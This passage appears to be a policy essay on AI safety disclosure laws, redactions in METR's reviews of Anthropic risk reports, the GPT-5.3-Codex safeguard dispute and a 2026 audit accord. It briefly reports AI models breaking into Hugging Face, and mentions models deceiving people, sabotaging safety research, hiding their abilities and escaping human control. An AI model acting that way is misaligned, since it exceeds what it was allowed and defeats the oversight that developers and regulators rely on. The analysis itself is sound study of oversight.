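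Supporters of the result argue that consistency is valuable in itself. When Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California for "reducing patchwork policy" and giving companies clearer expectations while the federal government had not acted. The case is stronger than that phrase suggests, because only a handful of companies fall under these laws and each sells the same models in every state. If the states require the same document, a company can write one good framework instead of several cautious ones, and its engineers can spend the saved time on safety work. Readers can also compare companies more easily. A court's ruling in one state on what counts as a necessary redaction would help officials in the other, and Congress would have a tested text to adopt.

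Critics reply that copying California's law adds little. As Lapowsky pointed out, that law already required the companies to publish these documents, so repeating it in New York mainly lets a second attorney general punish violations. That helps if California's attorney general is busy or unwilling to act, but the limited benefit makes uniformity a weak reason for giving up the provisions that would have added the most.

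The argument about conflicting rules applies best to what companies publish. Two states could cause trouble for a developer by requiring different formats or allowing different redactions. Letting New York's attorney general read the full framework would not have caused such a conflict, because the developer would have published the same document in both states and shown one official the copy it already had to keep. Reporting stolen weights earlier would not have broken any California rule either.

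Developers could make a better objection on security grounds. If many states followed New York's June bill, many offices might hold descriptions of how each company protects its models, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure office. States could reduce that risk by letting officials read the document on the developer's premises, or by having one state inspect it on behalf of the others. None of the four letters and memos raised this problem or proposed a solution like these.

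## 2026: what was published, withheld and disputed once the rules applied

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's act, so early evidence of how developers use the exemptions comes mainly from California. Much of it concerns Anthropic, which several times showed METR, a non-profit evaluator, evidence that it kept from the public. METR's findings had little to do with the redaction clause that lobbyists and legislators had argued over. Anthropic sometimes left evidence out of a report without blacking anything out, and the most disputed redactions of the year were in a document that SB 53 does not cover.

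### What companies published before they had to

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough picture of disclosure just before the law applied. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average was 40 out of 100, a significant decline according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* puts the previous average at 58 and reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

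These figures may overstate how much companies reduced their disclosures. The team had made several indicators stricter and added companies it had never scored, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, so the average could have dropped even if no company disclosed less. Meta and Mistral had been scored before, but the stricter indicators might account for part of their declines. The index also covers subjects outside the safety laws, such as training data and environmental impact. The scores predate SB 53, so they don't measure its effects, but they give some support to Anthropic's argument in 2025 that companies may withdraw voluntary disclosures unless a law stops them.

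Some organizations already explained their redactions voluntarily. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who worked on it, listed in an online comment what the public version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of these omissions had affected the conclusions. In October 2025 METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found that the company's public reasons justified the redactions on balance. A few months later SB 53 required similar explanations, but only for the documents it requires developers to publish.

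### A dispute about wording

Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". An accusation against OpenAI soon showed that flexibility can also make a framework hard to enforce.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework,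 which by its own reading required the safeguards in fewer cases. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute was about what a published sentence promised, and nobody complained about a redaction. If a developer may settle such an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, its framework binds it less than readers would suppose. Auditors might have flagged this passage as too unclear to check, but legislators cut the audit requirement from SB 53.

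The episode also supports the case for publication. The Midas Project had no special access, and it could make its complaint because OpenAI had published a rule and then a report on the model's risk level. If OpenAI had filed both confidentially with a state office, an official or an employee would have had to raise the issue. The complaint is still only an accusation, however, and a watchdog that finds a discrepancy cannot sue under SB 53 and can do little more than publicise it.

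Reviews of the law have been harsher about its design. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale and finds only partial or vague alignment. It describes the law as offering "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for verified compliance. That description is fair for the frameworks, which are plans, but less so for the model reports, in which developers must summarise tests they have already run. The analysis appeared ten days after the law took effect, too early to judge much of the companies' behaviour.

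Reviews of what developers do are rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives three reasons why outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their frameworks: most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audit exists. The scarcity of information also makes it hard to judge whether exemptions have gone too far, because outsiders cannot tell how much is being withheld.

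### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. After SB 53 took effect, it continued to show outsiders more than it published. METR (2026) reviewed one of these reports in March 2026, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text, commented on the redactions, and thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly, with some exceptions.

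The next review, in May, was less favorable. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, meaning the use of AI to develop more capable AI, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

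This report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on evidence that the public could see only in summary, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey itself. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

An evaluator who checks only redactions can therefore approve a document that omits almost all of its evidence. SB 53's justification duty likewise does not apply to evidence that a developer leaves out of a summary. METR could identify the problem here because it knew what kind of evidence the summary was based on and had experience with such surveys.

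*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

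The public sentence accurately stated the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

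The August report mostly passes the test that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, because readers of the public and private versions would both have concluded that the risk was low. But the public version would have been much less useful to a reader who wanted to know how close the company was to its warning threshold. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also be difficult to apply, because the evaluators who read the private version agreed with the company about that risk.

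### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a longer study of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the evaluators worked. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

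METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

The public part of the evidence is a benchmark index, a single score that combines many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably conclude that little had changed or that the rate of progress had nearly tripled. METR's judgment also drew on evidence that readers could not see.

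Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. As a result, readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in a phrase that Brinsa quotes.

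One of Anthropic's redactions covered the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) regretted this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He inferred that the benchmark figures were only the case METR was allowed to make, and that the private evidence made a stronger one. But the evaluators were cautious about their own numbers, and METR wrote that much of the private evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so it may have been informative but pointed in several directions. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

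Anthropic said it had redacted confidential material that might speed up its competitors' work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

This argument is better than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy because, if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it would spread the danger. Withholding the details would then serve both the company's commercial interest and public safety. Without a right to redact, Anthropic might also have kept METR out or shown it much less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them "if this is what it takes to get the report".

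The argument becomes stronger as the findings become more alarming, because a company whose research is speeding up quickly has more information that would help its rivals, and so more reason to withhold evidence of the speed-up. The argument also covers more than methods. A training technique would plainly help a competitor, but an estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI might not, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind.

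In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made a broader case for publication. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of losing control over AI is so young that companies make few claims an auditor could simply verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. In her view, safety standards cannot develop if everyone relies on opaque judgment. Even a trustworthy evaluator with full access cannot replace public evidence, she argues, because other researchers need that evidence to judge whether the evaluator's methods are any good.

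### Whether any law governed the redactions

The terms on which Anthropic gave METR access governed the redactions in METR's report, and no AI disclosure law did. SB 53's redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, while this was METR's own report on work that no statute required. Anthropic's terms differ from the clause in several ways.

| | SB 53's redaction clause | Terms of METR's assessment |
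|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer's framework and model reports | The evaluator's report |
| What the company may remove | What is necessary to protect trade secrets or security, or to comply with other laws | Any non-public information |
| Who explains the gap | The developer | The evaluator, within limits; the company also gave a general reason |
| What readers learn | The character of the redaction and the reason for it | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

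SB 53 requires a developer to say what kind of information it removed, but not whether the missing passage would have changed a reader's mind. METR's terms gave the company much more freedom, but they also let METR tell readers whether the missing passage would have mattered, and METR did so.

The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would have checked whether a company followed its framework, not how fast its research was moving, so they would not have helped here. New York's act was not yet in force. California's officials may have learned something related from Anthropic's internal-use summaries, and the EU AI Office from Anthropic's model reports, but no rule required that either receive the text METR wrote.

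On 27 November, Anthropic's British office received a letter from Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business, innovation, science and trade. He asked the company to provide the full METR safety report or explain each redaction within a week, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

The company refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions were all made to remove highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. White, who heads the British office, accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

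Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking instead for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee doing "essential scrutiny". He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

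In his second letter, Byrne distinguished between publishing information and sharing it in confidence. California's expert group had done the same in 2025, when it suggested that sensitive commercial information could go to a government able to keep it secure. White's stated reason concerned what rival developers would learn, and a committee that kept the report secret would not reveal it to them. Anthropic could still object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, or that politicians would need technical help to interpret the data, but White raised neither objection in her letter. Byrne cited no power to compel the company.

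### Confidential filings and enforcement

The public knows very little about what developers have sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a default quarterly schedule, under which a company would have filed three internal-use summaries by the end of September 2026. If the San Francisco Public Press was right that the law covers five companies, the office may hold about fifteen summaries. Outsiders have no better way to estimate the number than from the filing schedule. The state's annual reports, due from January 2027, need not mention these summaries.

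*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what the filings should contain. It divides the information into four groups: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply, and who is in charge. For each group, it weighs the benefits of disclosure against the risks and considers how to reduce those risks. The list is meant for both public system cards and the private reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. An official who adopted it could ask a developer why a whole category was missing, which is difficult under SB 53 because the law requires only a summary.

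The European Commission could enforce the AI Act against developers from August 2026, but the Code requires them to publish a summary only when necessary, so the absence of one does not prove a breach. An outsider would have to read the confidential report to judge whether publication was necessary.

Officials elsewhere have relied on general law instead. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report the loss of control unless it had injured or killed someone. The company might still have had to report deception by the models, but only to the state. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI after an AI security breach, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition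 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. The allegation does not concern anything the company redacted.

The break-in also preceded a change in OpenAI's public position. In August its global affairs team wrote that SB 53 should go further, although the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, but a company worried about catastrophe would want officials to see more, while one protecting its lead could be content with any rule that was expensive to follow.

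### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI took the trade-secret argument to federal court on 29 December 2025, when it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a different statute, AB 2013. That law, which Newsom signed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post documentation about their training data, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* by Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026). It took effect on the same day as SB 53. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

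xAI made three constitutional claims. It argued that the state was taking its property, in the form of trade secrets, without compensation; that the law compelled it to speak; and that the wording was too vague. In January it asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued, warning that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. To show that it had guarded the information, the company described several protective measures, including documents it has employees sign, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

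Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request in early March. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A company normally has to show that it is likely to win before a court will suspend a law. Bernal did find that xAI was entitled to sue, partly because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. According to PPC Land, the property claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract. xAI had to show that the particular information AB 2013 would force it to publish met the legal definition of a trade secret.

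A trade-secret claim usually stands until somebody contests it, but in court xAI had to prove its claim. Proving that a dataset is valuable and well guarded is not enough, because AB 2013 requires a high-level summary, which may reveal little of what makes the dataset valuable. To win on this point, a company has to explain to a judge which sentence in the summary would help a rival, and how.

California's Justice Department told CGTN (2026) that it "celebrates this key win". xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July supporting greater transparency. The institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large developers have a monopoly on what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can break it.

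The appeal could also matter for safety disclosures. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets, so they would find it hard to claim that the law takes their property, but the free-speech claim does not depend on secrecy. NetChoice made much the same argument against the RAISE Act in 2025, and a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could help a developer that objects to writing a safety framework at all.

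Even if California wins, the law may not produce much disclosure. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 under the state's unfair competition law, which private parties can also use. Detailed disclosure of training data could expose a developer to much larger claims under copyright or privacy law. The paper points out that developers may therefore find it rational to break the disclosure rule. Secrecy for this reason has little to do with competitors, so it would be misleading to justify it as trade secret protection.

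### Outside auditors and the next rules

Audits returned in September 2026 through a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

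Officials from the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have the standards, a weakness that SB 1047 shared.

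Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor's contract will largely determine what the auditor may tell the public or the government, unless the signatories agree on common terms. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful minimum because an auditor on those terms could at least disclose that the company had removed something and whether the removal affected the findings. Under a stricter contract, the public could learn only that an audit had taken place. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the White House that companies need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. A confidential audit would do little to build that confidence, though it might still improve safety inside the company.

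Congress could obtain the missing evidence without passing a disclosure law. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. A subpoena would test whether the company's reasons for secrecy apply to elected officials as well as to competitors. In her letter to the Commons committee, White mentioned that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. An official enforcing that limit would also need much the same evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, because they would have to measure how fast a company's research was moving.

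New York's new office will face a smaller version of this problem when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will need a way to protect unredacted frameworks from public-records requests before it asks developers for them.
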